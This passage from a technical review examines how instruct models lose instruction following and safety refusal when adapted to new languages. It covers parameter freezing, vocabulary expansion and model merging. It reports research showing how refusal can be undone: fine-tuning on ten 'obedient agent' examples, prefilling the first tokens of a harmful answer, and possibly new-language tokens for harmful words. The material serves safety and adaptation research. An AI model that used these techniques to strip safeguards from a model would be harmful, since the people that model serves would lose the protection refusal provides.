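| What stays frozen | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Safety | Translation into Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 67.5 | 32.6 | 85.1 | 23.0 |
| Nothing (full fine-tuning) | 36.9 | 5.2 | 81.6 | 36.7 |
| Columns, by size and input activity (SSU) | 67.0 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 37.1 |
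| Columns, by input activity alone | 67.8 | 24.5 | 84.3 | 37.2 |
| Columns, by size alone | 49.7 | 8.9 | 82.8 | 36.6 |
| Columns, at random | 56.4 | 12.5 | 83.8 | 37.3 |
| Rows, by size and input activity | 54.8 | 11.3 | 84.6 | 36.9 |
| Single weights, by size and input activity | 45.7 | 7.7 | 82.9 | 38.3 |
| Weights with small gradients on Igbo (GMT) | 49.2 | 7.3 | 81.2 | 38.3 |

Part of the benefit comes from training fewer weights. Freezing random columns in the 7B model cut the chat and instruction-following loss, averaged over all five languages, from 34.1 to 18.2 per cent, almost the same result as freezing random matrices with HFT. Choosing the columns by SSU's score cut the loss further, to 5.9 per cent.

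Input activity accounts for most of that further gain. A score based on activity alone, adapted from another pruning method, SparseGPT, protects almost as well as the full score. Scoring by weight size alone does worse than choosing weights at random. These results support the explanation from the algebra that the loss arises mainly where training changes weights whose inputs are active on English instructions.

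It may also explain why freezing single weights fails. That method freezes the highest-scoring weights but can leave small weights on very active inputs trainable. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, scales its steps so that small weights can move about as far as large ones, and such a change has a large effect when the input is active. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

GMT may protect the model poorly because it selects single weights, since selecting single weights from English data protected the model no better. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead blame GMT's use of target-language gradients, because the plain text has no chat template and optimising for it may corrupt instruction following. GMT's changing selection is a less likely cause, because LoTA, a related method that fixes its selection after 100 trial steps on the target text, scored only 44.9 on IFEval with half of the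 weights frozen. A version of SSU that chose whole columns from Igbo gradients would show whether using target-language gradients matters.

The data used for scoring matters less than one might expect. When Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced OLMo 2's instruction data with Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, the safety score was 84.9. Protecting refusal may not require many examples of it, perhaps because refusing and answering depend on the same active inputs. The evidence for this is weak because there were only 3.5 points of safety to save on Igbo.

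They also varied the share of frozen columns from 0 to 87.5 per cent in steps of 12.5. Chat and safety scores generally rose with the share, and several English scores levelled off at around 60 per cent. Most Igbo scores fell, and those on knowledge questions fell sharply beyond 37.5 per cent. The gradual improvement in chat and safety suggests that the instruct model's behaviour depends on a large part of the network. SSU freezes the highest-scoring columns first, so if a few columns held all of that behaviour, freezing the first 12.5 per cent should have protected it.

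### AdaLoRA forgets less and learns less

AdaLoRA came second to SSU on chat and instruction following but learned almost nothing of the new languages. At 7B, its average score for translation into the target languages was 19.9, against 20.1 for the original model and 31.0 for SSU. The comparison may be unfair to AdaLoRA, because all the methods used a learning rate of 5e-5, without an exhaustive search for the best settings, and LoRA-type methods often need a higher rate. Li and Lee's two LoRA runs on Llama 2 showed that both learning and damage can depend heavily on the learning rate.

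After training on Igbo, the 7B model with AdaLoRA scored 66.9 on IFEval, close to the original 67.5, but its safety score fell to 80.5, lower than the 81.6 under full fine-tuning. On Hausa, the two methods had nearly equal safety scores, 80.6 and 80.7, although AdaLoRA preserved far more instruction following. A good IFEval score and a failure to learn the language therefore don't guarantee that a model has kept its refusal behavior.

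Training only a small number of weights can still damage other abilities. S2FT, which trains a small selected part of the network, preserved English well when it trained only one kind of feed-forward matrix. When it also trained part of the attention output, the GSM8K score fell by 62 per cent.

### Loss of access or loss of ability

A model that no longer follows instructions may still have the ability but fail to use it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that much apparent forgetting is of this kind, which they call spurious forgetting.

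Their main experiment trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 training steps. To test whether the model had lost the facts, they briefly retrained copies of it on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent in copies taken at step 150, and to 96 per cent in copies taken at the end of the new training. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must still have stored those answers.

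Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that taught it to be an absolutely obedient agent. The share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100 per cent to zero. Training on ten more examples, which paired harmful requests with refusals, brought it back to about 99 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the biography experiment that the model had kept the ability, because refusals are so similar to each other. Ten examples might be enough to teach a model to refuse from scratch, or to refuse nearly everything. Training a base model on the same ten would have been a useful control.

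Later work suggests that both kinds of forgetting can occur together. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked its recall of old ones. Recall dropped, but removing the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

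They conclude that training first moves many internal representations in a common direction, towards the new answers, which hides the old facts. Slower changes specific to each fact then permanently erode the old facts. The common shift partly reversed as training continued when the new facts were arbitrary, but it remained useful and never reversed when the new subjects gave clues to their answers.

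Plain Igbo text probably resembles the second case, since a shift towards Igbo words helps to predict nearly every sentence. The adapted OLMo 2 models' answers are consistent with this. On AlpacaEval's English prompts, GMT models mixed languages in 16.9 per cent of responses, HFT models in 6.4 per cent and SSU models in 1.0 per cent. When asked how to care for a wooden table, an HFT model trained on Igbo answered in a mixture of English and Igbo, recommending a soft duster and a mild detergent. It could evidently still interpret the request and give relevant advice.

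The timing fits less well. Yamaguchi and colleagues also ran full fine-tuning on only 20 million tokens of Igbo, or about 1,200 steps. AlpacaEval fell to 17.1, more than half as far as it fell after 200 million tokens, but IFEval was still at 64.5, against 36.9 after the longer run. An abrupt loss of access like the one in the biographies should have appeared long before step 1,200. These were separate runs with their own learning-rate schedules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the IFEval loss builds up slowly.

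Preventing the loss with SSU does not show whether the loss would have been reversible. Testing that would require trying to restore the behaviour of a fully trained Igbo model, either with a few English instructions or by Palit and colleagues' method of removing one direction from each update.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

A second explanation concerns refusal alone. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. They compared instruct models with their base versions at each position in a set of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities:

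$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{instruct}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{instruct}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}.$$

$D$ is zero when the two models agree. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, $D$ was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

Two further tests suggest that the first few tokens of an answer strongly influence whether it is harmful. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of harmful requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they gave the chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42.1 per cent of cases.

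They then fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat while restraining changes to the opening tokens. Their loss multiplies the usual gradient for each training token $y_t$ by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_\theta(y_t)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and both probabilities are conditional on the text so far. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes the training token more likely than the original did. A large $\beta_t$ makes it shrink sooner, and they set $\beta_t$ high only for the first five tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, the model gave harmful answers to 23.4 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 3.2 per cent under the restraint, and it learned to summarise almost as well. Gemma hardly became less safe with either method.

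The depth of refusal also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged preference training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. Neither study measured OLMo 2.

In OLMo 2, continued pretraining usually weakened refusal less than chat and instruction following, although refusal might be expected to go first if it depends on a few opening tokens. Averaged over languages, full fine-tuning lowered the chat and instruction-following score by about a third but the safety score by at most about a tenth. The largest drop in safety was for Hausa at 13B, from 82.1 to 65.7.

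The format of the training text may explain why shallow refusal is easy to remove with chat-formatted data but less vulnerable to plain text. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, every training example contained an answer to a user, so training acted directly on the position where a refusal begins. Plain Igbo text has no such position, so training on it can disturb refusal through shared weights but doesn't teach the model to put other words there. A refusal also needs only its opening to remain intact, whereas an answer that must meet all of IFEval's conditions can go wrong at any point.

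Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Among the 7B models, full fine-tuning on Igbo lowered IFEval scores the most of any language but harmed safety the least, so a single loss of access to all post-trained behaviour is unlikely to explain both effects. AdaLoRA training caused a loss of refusal but left instruction following almost intact, which also suggests that the causes are at least partly separate.

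### Embeddings and output head stayed trainable

SSU does not score or freeze the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors on the way in, or the output head, which turns vectors into token scores on the way out, so "half frozen" refers only to the weights between them. The 7B model kept 99.9 per cent of its safety average while both matrices were free to change, so changes to them were not enough to remove refusal in these runs, which kept the original vocabulary. Those changes may still have caused some of the remaining loss on AlpacaEval. Zheng and colleagues found the input embeddings and lowest layers especially important. When they froze the embeddings and the bottom six layers during obedient-agent training, the model complied with only 1.2 per cent of harmful requests, instead of 99.8 per cent. Yamaguchi and colleagues report no SSU run with the embedding matrix and output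 head frozen.

Hausa and Igbo use the Latin alphabet, so their text shares more tokens with English than Nepali, Kyrgyz or Amharic text does, and training on it changes more of the input embeddings that English uses. Under full fine-tuning, these two languages caused the largest IFEval losses at both model sizes. With SSU, they had the two highest IFEval scores of the five at both sizes, although SSU left the embeddings just as free to change. The extra damage from a shared alphabet therefore seems to depend on changes in the layers between the two tables, not on altered embeddings alone.

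## How new vocabulary and new embeddings disturb a trained model

The OLMo 2 experiments kept the model's original vocabulary, but many developers change it when they add a language, because a tokenizer built mostly from English text makes other languages slow and expensive to process. The change adds thousands of rows to the embedding matrix and the output head, none of which existed during post-training.

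### Why some languages need more tokens

Most developers build a tokenizer by byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes or characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in Amharic, Thai or Hindi stay split into fragments. These languages also start at a disadvantage because UTF-8, the usual text encoding, uses three bytes for each of their characters and one for each English letter.

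Gosal, Xu and colleagues found in *Bilingual Adaptation of Monolingual Foundation Models* (2024) that Llama 2's tokenizer uses an average of 1.86 tokens per English word and 5.06 per Arabic word. Mundra, Kishore and colleagues report 2.89 for English, 7.47 for Hindi and 12.66 for Tamil in *An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion and Initialization Approaches for Language Models* (2024). The two English figures differ, so languages can be safely compared only within each paper.

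A model runs its whole network once for every token it writes, so more tokens mean slower answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that Amharic takes 3.48 times more inference steps with Qwen2.5's default vocabulary, even though that vocabulary has 152,000 tokens. Fragmented text also fills more of the model's context window, and commercial providers usually charge by the token. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) extended an earlier comparison of prices in English and Japanese to 21 more languages and found the same unfairness to be widespread. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for comparing tokenizers, still cites higher costs for low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts as part of its motivation.

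The evidence that fewer tokens also make a better model is mixed. Gosal and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the same Arabic and English text with the original vocabulary and with one twice as large. The original vocabulary gave the lower Arabic loss, 0.637 against 0.654 after adjustment for token length, but it split the Arabic text into about 3.5 times as many tokens, so training took far more computing. With equal numbers of Arabic tokens, the larger vocabulary had the lower loss, 0.654 against 0.667. New vocabulary mainly improves efficiency, and a developer who starts from an instruct model has to weigh that against the risk to the model's behaviour.

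### Expanding or replacing the vocabulary

The usual method is vocabulary expansion. Yamaguchi and colleagues followed these steps in 2024:

1. Train a separate tokenizer, here with 50,000 tokens, on text in the target language.
2. Select its 10,000 most frequent tokens that the model lacks.
3. Add a row for each one to the embedding matrix and to the output head.
4. Give each new row starting values.
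5. Continue pretraining on plain text, so that the model learns to use the new tokens.

In Llama 2 7B, where each embedding row holds 4,096 numbers, 10,000 new tokens add about 82 million parameters to the existing 6.7 billion. In *Exploring Design Choices for Building Language-Specific LLMs*, Tejaswi, Gupta and Choi (2024) rank the new tokens below the old ones, so the tokenizer applies the old merges first and an English instruction reaches the model as almost the same tokens as before. Even after Gosal and colleagues doubled Llama 2's vocabulary, an English word took 1.85 tokens on average instead of 1.86.

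Vocabulary replacement swaps old tokens for new ones. Gosal and colleagues tried replacing the least frequent 30 per cent of Llama 2's tokens with Arabic ones, which kept the total at 32,000 but raised the English figure to 1.92. Other developers have replaced the whole vocabulary. Reinitialising embeddings is a separate operation that overwrites token vectors, whether or not the vocabulary changes. Expansion needs starting values only for the new rows, whereas full replacement leaves few old vectors to reuse. Full replacement is probably the riskier choice for an instruct model, since English words may be split into unfamiliar pieces, and removing a chat marker from the vocabulary also removes its trained rows.

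Adding more tokens brings diminishing returns. Tejaswi and colleagues found that about 10,000 new tokens were enough to bring the token counts of their target languages close to that of English. When they trained Llama 2 7B on 100,000 Hindi documents, it scored 23.5 on translation into Hindi with 1,000 new tokens, 25.2 with 10,000 and 25.0 with 50,000. With 200,000 documents, the scores were 26.5, 27.3 and 27.9 respectively. A large vocabulary needs enough text to train its embedding rows, and little text is available in languages such as Igbo.

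### Starting values for the new rows

To see why starting values matter, suppose the old tokenizer splits the Hindi word नमक ("salt") into its three letters, and the developer adds the whole word as a token. The model scores each next token $v$ by taking the dot product of the model's current internal state $h$ and the token's row $o_v$ in the output head, $z_v = h \cdot o_v$. The token's probability is $e^{z_v}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z_u}$ over all tokens $u$.

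Suppose each row has only two numbers. The three letters have the rows $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(2,3)$, and the only other token, an English word, has the row $(1,1)$. In the middle of an English sentence, the state is $h = (-3,-3)$. The letters then score −9, −12 and −15, and the English word scores −6, which gives it a probability of 95.0 per cent. The table shows what happens when the developer adds a row for नमक.

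| Starting values | New row | Score | Probability of नमक, % | Probability of the English word, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, close to zero | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 99.7 | 0.2 |
| Mean of all old rows | (1.75, 1.75) | −10.5 | 1.0 | 94.0 |
| Mean of the three letters | (2, 2) | −12 | 0.2 | 94.8 |

Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a model can work well even when all its scores are negative. In that case, a new row near zero gives its token a score near zero, which is higher than every old token's score. Setting the new row to the mean of the three letters' rows avoids this because the word's score is then always the average of the letters' scores, so the word is unlikely in an English sentence if the letters are.

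Mundra and colleagues measured this failure in Llama 2 7B. They added about 25,000 tokens for Hindi, Tamil, Russian and German and tested the model before any further training. When the new embedding rows started with random values, the model scored zero on English question answering and 33.3 per cent, which is chance, on an English inference test. When each new row started as the mean of all the old rows, the scores were 77.4 and 60.5. The original weights were unchanged in both cases, and English prompts consist almost entirely of old tokens, so the new output rows must have caused nearly all of the damage.

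Researchers use "mean initialisation" for both of the averages in the table. Averaging all old rows gives every new token the same vector, while averaging a token's pieces gives different tokens different vectors. The second method ignores order, so any rearrangement of the letters in नमक would start with the same vector. It is also a crude substitute for the original input, which the model processed as three vectors in sequence and combined in its layers.

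More elaborate methods use information from other models. For each new token, Gosal and colleagues tried averaging the vectors of the five old tokens most similar in meaning, according to a separate embedding model. They also tried fitting a linear map from the vectors of Jais, an Arabic–English model, to Llama 2's, using the 21,377 tokens the two vocabularies share. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B with its vocabulary doubled.

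| Starting values | Loss at the first training step | Arabic loss after 39.7 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all old rows | 7.22 | 0.659 |
| Mean of the pieces | 5.47 | 0.653 |
| Five similar tokens | 5.49 | 0.649 |
| Map from Jais | 4.80 | 0.649 |

Long training removed most of the difference between methods of setting the new embeddings' starting values. With little training text, the effect of poor starting values lasts longer. After Tejaswi and colleagues trained on 100,000 Hindi documents, random starting values gave a translation score of 17.8, averaging the embeddings of the old tokens that make up each new token gave 25.2, and FOCUS, a more complex method based on similarity, gave 24.3. Mundra and colleagues' own method, which learns a weighted average of old embeddings for each new token, was clearly better on Llama 2 before further training, but they report that simple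 averages perform comparably overall.

Later work has refined these methods, but the simple ones are still used. *Token Distillation* (2025) reports that most recent proposals still copy or combine old vectors, and *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment* (2025) set each new token's vector to the mean of its pieces' vectors in an online-shopping model. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) describes such averages as a reasonable start but no substitute for what the model learns from seeing the tokens in context.

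### How much probability a refusal loses

The same arithmetic applies to the first word of a refusal. If the new tokens together receive a share $s$ of the probability, every old token keeps the same fraction of what it had:

$$p_{\text{new}}(v) = (1-s)\,p_{\text{old}}(v).$$

If the new tokens take a share $s$ of 5 per cent of the probability, the chance that the model begins a refusal falls from 0.90 to 0.855. The order of the old tokens doesn't change, so refusing does not become less likely relative to complying in the old vocabulary, but the model can now also write something in the new vocabulary.

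When the new rows all equal the mean of the old ones, $s$ has an upper limit. The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so $k$ such rows added to $n$ old ones can take at most $k/(n+k)$ of the probability. This limit is 7.2 per cent for 10,000 tokens added to the 128,000 of Llama 3.1, and half for Llama 2 with its vocabulary doubled. The real share is much smaller whenever the model clearly prefers some old token. In the example with नमक, the limit is 20 per cent and the share was 1 per cent. Initializing each new row as the mean of its pieces sets no such limit, because many new tokens may share one high-scoring piece, but the Hindi pieces should all score low in an English answer.

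Mundra and colleagues prove that if each new row is a weighted average of old rows, with no negative weights and a total weight of one, no new token can score higher than the highest-scoring old token. A model that always writes the highest-scoring token will therefore write the same thing as before. Both kinds of mean satisfy the condition. In their demonstration, Llama 2 continued "I don't want to eat" with the same words before and after such an expansion, but produced gibberish when the new rows were random.

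The guarantee covers only prompts made entirely of old tokens, and only before training starts. It does not cover sampling, in which the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If new tokens had even a 0.1 per cent chance at each step, about one 100-token answer in ten would contain at least one new token. This estimate follows from the formula, and none of these papers measured the rate on an instruct model.

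### Chat markers during training

Once training starts, the old rows change as well. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, let $h_t$ be the state from which the model predicts $x_t$, and let $p_t(v)$ be the probability it gives to token $v$ there. The gradient of the next-token loss for an output row is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_v} = \sum_t \big(p_t(v) - \mathbf{1}[x_t = v]\big)\, h_t,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x_t = v]$ is 1 if $v$ really came next and 0 otherwise. For a chat marker it is always 0 in plain text, which is why training there only lowers the marker's score. The change to the row also affects the marker's score in other contexts. Each plain gradient step changes the score in some other state $h'$ by

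$$-\eta \sum_t p_t(\text{marker})\,(h_t \cdot h').$$

If the state $h'$ at the end of an English answer points in roughly the same direction as the states in the new text, the end-of-turn marker becomes less likely after that answer too.

With plain gradient steps, this effect would be negligible because the markers' probabilities are tiny. But Yamaguchi and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each gradient by its typical recent size plus a small constant, $10^{-8}$ in their runs. A very small gradient that keeps the same sign can therefore move a weight about as far as a large one, unless it is small compared with that constant. How far the markers' rows move would have to be measured.

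The model looks up a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. The markers never appear, so their input embeddings get no gradient from the loss. Weight decay, which shrinks all trained weights slightly at every step, can still change them. With Yamaguchi and colleagues' settings (a decay of 0.01, 30,517 steps and a learning rate that averages half of its peak of 5e-5), weight decay would shrink them by about 0.8 per cent in total. Each marker's input embedding stays nearly the same, but training changes the layers that process it, so it may no longer have the same effect.

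Some models have tied embeddings, meaning that the input and output tables share one matrix. In these models, the gradient update to the output row also changes the input vector at the start of each turn. Llama 2 has separate matrices, while RoBERTa, a small older model, has a shared one. An instruct model with tied embeddings may therefore be more vulnerable, but this is an inference from the gradient, and these papers do not test it.

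One experiment provides direct evidence that the markers' rows matter. Yamaguchi and colleagues took Llama 3.1 models with new vocabulary, which they had already merged with the original model, and copied back the original rows for the special tokens. This raised the average IFEval score from 39 to 47 per cent. They copied input and output rows together, so the result doesn't show which of the two had gone wrong.

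### Harmful words as new tokens

Expansion also changes how requests in the target language are split into tokens. Suppose the Hindi word for "poison" was once tokenized letter by letter and is now a single token. Any safety examples with the word would have used the letter tokens. The model has never seen a refusal follow the new token, and the plain text from which it learns the token's meaning contains no refusals either.

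If training places a new-language token for "poison" close to the English word in the model's internal representations, refusal learned in English could carry over. Refusal could even improve, since a model can't recognise a harmful request that it doesn't understand. But the model might learn enough about the word to give useful instructions before the word begins to trigger refusal. Both outcomes are speculative, because Mundra et al., Tejaswi et al. and Gosal et al. all worked with base models and did not test refusal.

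A simple experiment could separate the effect of the new tokens from the effect of continued pretraining. An expanded vocabulary still contains all the old tokens, so a tester could send an adapted instruct model the same harmful requests twice, once encoded with the new tokens and once with only the old ones. A lower refusal rate with the new tokens would suggest that they weaken refusal.

### Training the embeddings first

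Badly placed rows can also damage the layers beneath them. The gradient that the output head sends back into the network is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} = \sum_v p_t(v)\, o_v - o_{x_t}.$$

A training step moves the hidden state towards the embedding row of the token that came next and away from the average of the rows the model expected. If that token is new and its row is random, the step adjusts the whole network to match a meaningless vector, so the first steps can be very disruptive. When Gosal and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of Llama 2's vocabulary and initialised the new rows randomly, the first-step loss was 16.3, worse than the 10.4 a model would get by guessing evenly among 32,000 tokens. When they initialised the new rows to the mean of all old rows, the loss was 9.2.

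One remedy is to freeze the layers and train only the embedding matrix and output head for a while. Gosal and colleagues did this on 15 billion tokens, nine parts Arabic to one part English, before training the full model. They report that it improved the Arabic loss by up to 2 per cent, which they attribute to better alignment in scale and direction between old and new vectors. Few languages have that much text, but Tejaswi and colleagues used only 10 million tokens with a high learning rate and found that the model usually reached the same loss sooner, sometimes with slightly better final results.

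This stage doesn't always help. When Tejaswi and colleagues used a tenth of their Hindi data for it, accuracy on Hindi sentiment was 86.5 per cent, compared with 92.1 per cent when they used the mean of the pieces alone. They suspect the new vectors had drifted too far from the old ones. *Token Distillation* notes that starting from random values and then running a stage like this works less well than choosing better starting values.

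For an instruct model, this stage would protect the layers from the worst early gradients. But Gosal and colleagues trained both matrices in full, which in an instruct model would keep pushing down the output rows of the chat markers. Training only the new rows at this stage would avoid that.

### Forgetting in the 2024 experiments

All three 2024 papers report some loss of English, but none reports how much of it the new vocabulary caused. After Tejaswi and colleagues added 10,000 tokens to Llama 2 7B's vocabulary and trained the model on 100,000 Hindi documents, its score on an English test of factual recall fell from 73.2 to 62.2. Its English sentiment score fell by 6.5 points, while its scores for story completion and inference rose by 3.0 and 0.2. They report no English scores for a model trained on the same Hindi text with the old vocabulary, so the training alone could have caused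 the loss.

Mundra and colleagues saw English scores drop early in training, although a fifth of their training text was English, and then recover. They show this only for RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words instead of writing text, so the result is a poor guide to how a modern assistant would behave.

Gosal and colleagues focused on replay. Trained on one part English to nine parts Arabic, Llama 2 7B had an English loss of 1.546, almost exactly its original value. They also report no forgetting on downstream tests, but in their results the 7B model's English average fell from 54.1 to 52.3 per cent even with equal amounts of the two languages, while the 13B and 70B models improved by less than a point. A 13B model trained on nine parts Hindi to one part English lost 1.8 points. Llama 3 8B needed equal parts of English and Arabic, with textbooks, mathematics,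 code and reasoning data in the English half. Gosal and colleagues did not design any of these mixtures to preserve an assistant's behaviour.

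## Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with expanded vocabularies in seven languages

The vocabulary studies by Gosal, Mundra, Tejaswi and their colleagues used base models, so they could not measure what an assistant loses. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured this in a 2024 paper, revised in 2025. They added 10,000 tokens to the vocabularies of the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then trained a separate copy of each model on plain text in each of seven languages: Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. They also adapted Qwen3 14B, but only in Amharic, Bengali and Telugu.

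The training text came from MADLAD-400, a filtered collection of Common Crawl pages. Each run drew on up to 250,000 documents and processed 500 million tokens, 2.5 times as many as the OLMo 2 runs. The row for each new token started as the mean of the rows for the pieces into which the original tokenizer split it. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained only the embedding matrix, the output head, and the bottom two and top two layers, because they expected these parts to handle most of the language-specific processing. In Llama 3.1, these parts contain about a quarter of the weights, and the other 28 of the 32 layers stayed fixed.

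### English losses before any repair

Freezing most of the layers did not prevent heavy losses. The table gives English scores averaged over the languages, except for AlpacaEval, which covers only Amharic, Bengali and Telugu. It includes a control in which the models kept their original vocabulary and trained on text from the same collection.

| Test and model | Before training | After training, original vocabulary | After training, 10,000 new tokens |
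|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | 70 | 37 | 40 |
| IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 30 | 34 |
| IFEval, Qwen3 14B | 65 | 61 | 55 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 70 | 67 | 51 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 49 | 33 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 14B | 83 | 83 | 68 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 7B | 30.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 34.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen3 14B | 30.7 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| MT-Bench, Qwen2.5 7B | 4.19 | 3.34 | 3.37 |
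| MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.93 | 2.48 | 2.52 |
| MT-Bench, Qwen3 14B | 4.24 | 4.18 | 3.90 |

After continued pretraining with new tokens, Qwen2.5 lost 30 of its 70 points on IFEval and Llama 3.1 lost 39 of its 73. On AlpacaEval, both models went from winning almost a third of comparisons to about one in forty. The damage to arithmetic depended heavily on the language. Llama's GSM8K score was 55 after training on Bengali but 7 after training on Telugu.

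Knowledge declined less than performance on the other tests. Qwen2.5's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in English, fell from 73 to 70. Llama 2's knowledge had also held up after training on Traditional Chinese. Llama 3.1's MMLU score fell further, from 67 to 53, so part of its loss on the other tests may reflect general damage to the model.

### How much the new tokens contribute

The new tokens account for none of the IFEval loss in the two smaller models. Qwen2.5 lost 33 points with its original vocabulary and 30 with the new tokens, and Llama 3.1 lost 43 and 39. The small advantage for the new tokens is too inconsistent to count as a benefit, since it appears in only five of the seven languages for Qwen2.5 and four for Llama 3.1.

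On GSM8K, by contrast, the models with new tokens scored about 16 points lower than those without them, and the gap was almost the same for all three models. Training on the text alone therefore accounts for about 3 of the 19 points that Qwen2.5 lost, 35 of Llama's 51, and none of Qwen3's 15. The models with new tokens did worse in 15 of the 17 combinations of model and language.

For the smaller models, AlpacaEval can't separate the effect of expanding the vocabulary from that of continued pretraining, because training with the original vocabulary already brought their scores close to zero. Their MT-Bench scores are almost the same with either vocabulary.

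The new tokens may do more harm on GSM8K than on IFEval because the model starts to write them in English answers. When Qwen2.5 models with new tokens and no repair translated into English, at least 29 per cent of their output consisted of tokens added for another language. Their translations also scored worse, averaging 36.6 against 43.0 for the models that kept the original vocabulary. Using these tokens in English answers could easily disrupt a series of arithmetic steps. IFEval scores may only partly reflect this problem, since a program can check an answer for commas in any language. This would explain why the results on the two benchmarks differ, but Yamaguchi and colleagues do not report how often the GSM8K answers contained new tokens.

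With Qwen3, the effect of new vocabulary also seems to depend on how well the model handled the language before training. Its developers list Bengali and Telugu among its supported languages, but not Amharic. Each cell in the next table gives the score before training, after training with the original vocabulary, and after training with new tokens. Global MMLU is an exam in the target language.

| Qwen3 14B trained on | IFEval | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Global MMLU |
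|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 65 / 57 / 56 | 83 / 80 / 74 | 30.7 / 10.1 / 8.4 | 37 / 49 / 52 |
| Bengali | 65 / 62 / 58 | 83 / 84 / 79 | 30.7 / 24.2 / 9.1 | 58 / 57 / 39 |
| Telugu | 65 / 63 / 52 | 83 / 86 / 51 | 30.7 / 27.1 / 6.7 | 55 / 56 / 38 |

For Amharic, the text alone caused 8 of the 9 points lost on IFEval and nearly all the loss on AlpacaEval. For Telugu, it caused 2 of the 13 points lost on IFEval and less than a sixth of the AlpacaEval loss, and the new tokens appear to have caused the rest. The new tokens also lowered Qwen3's knowledge scores in Bengali and Telugu by nearly 20 points, although the training was meant to improve the model's performance in those languages.

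A likely reason is that Qwen3 already predicts Telugu text well, so training on more of it changes the weights little. New tokens replace familiar sequences of fragments with unfamiliar units, so the model has to relearn how to process the language. This is a hypothesis, since the comparison includes only one unfamiliar language, but it gives developers a reason to leave the vocabulary alone when a model already handles the language.

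### Problems with the comparison

Each run used the same number of tokens, but the new tokens cover more text than the original ones, so 500 million tokens contain far more Amharic when the vocabulary is larger. The models with new tokens therefore saw more documents, or the same documents more often.

If damage grows with the amount of text, some of the harm that seems to come from the new tokens comes from the extra text instead. This weakens the result on GSM8K but strengthens the one on IFEval, where the smaller models did no worse with new tokens despite training on more text. The extra text is still unlikely to explain Qwen3's 32-point fall on GSM8K after Telugu training, because the same number of steps with the original vocabulary caused no fall.

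Another problem with the Llama control is that training with the original vocabulary evidently damaged more than chat ability, which makes the control a poor estimate of the loss that the text alone must cause. After training on Amharic with its original vocabulary, Llama scored 27 on MMLU and 28 on an English reading test, both close to the 25 it would get by guessing. Its average reading score in the new languages fell from 54 to 30 with the original vocabulary but was 55 with new tokens. The IFEval result does not depend on the failed Amharic run, since the averages without Amharic are 32.5 with the original vocabulary and 34.5 with the new tokens.

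The comparison is therefore conclusive only for IFEval in the smaller models, which lost performance even without new tokens. New vocabulary probably adds substantial damage for arithmetic, and for Qwen3 in languages it could already handle. Measuring how much would require training on the same documents for the same number of passes, with and without the new tokens.

### Merging with the original model

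Yamaguchi and colleagues propose ElChat, a method meant to restore the lost abilities after training. It needs no further training and no base model. It combines the adapted model with the original, then copies back the original rows for the special tokens that form the chat template.

Merging takes a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the two models. ElChat uses spherical interpolation, which treats each pair of weight matrices as two long vectors with an angle $\Omega$ between them:

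$$W_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,W_{\text{original}} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,W_{\text{adapted}}.$$

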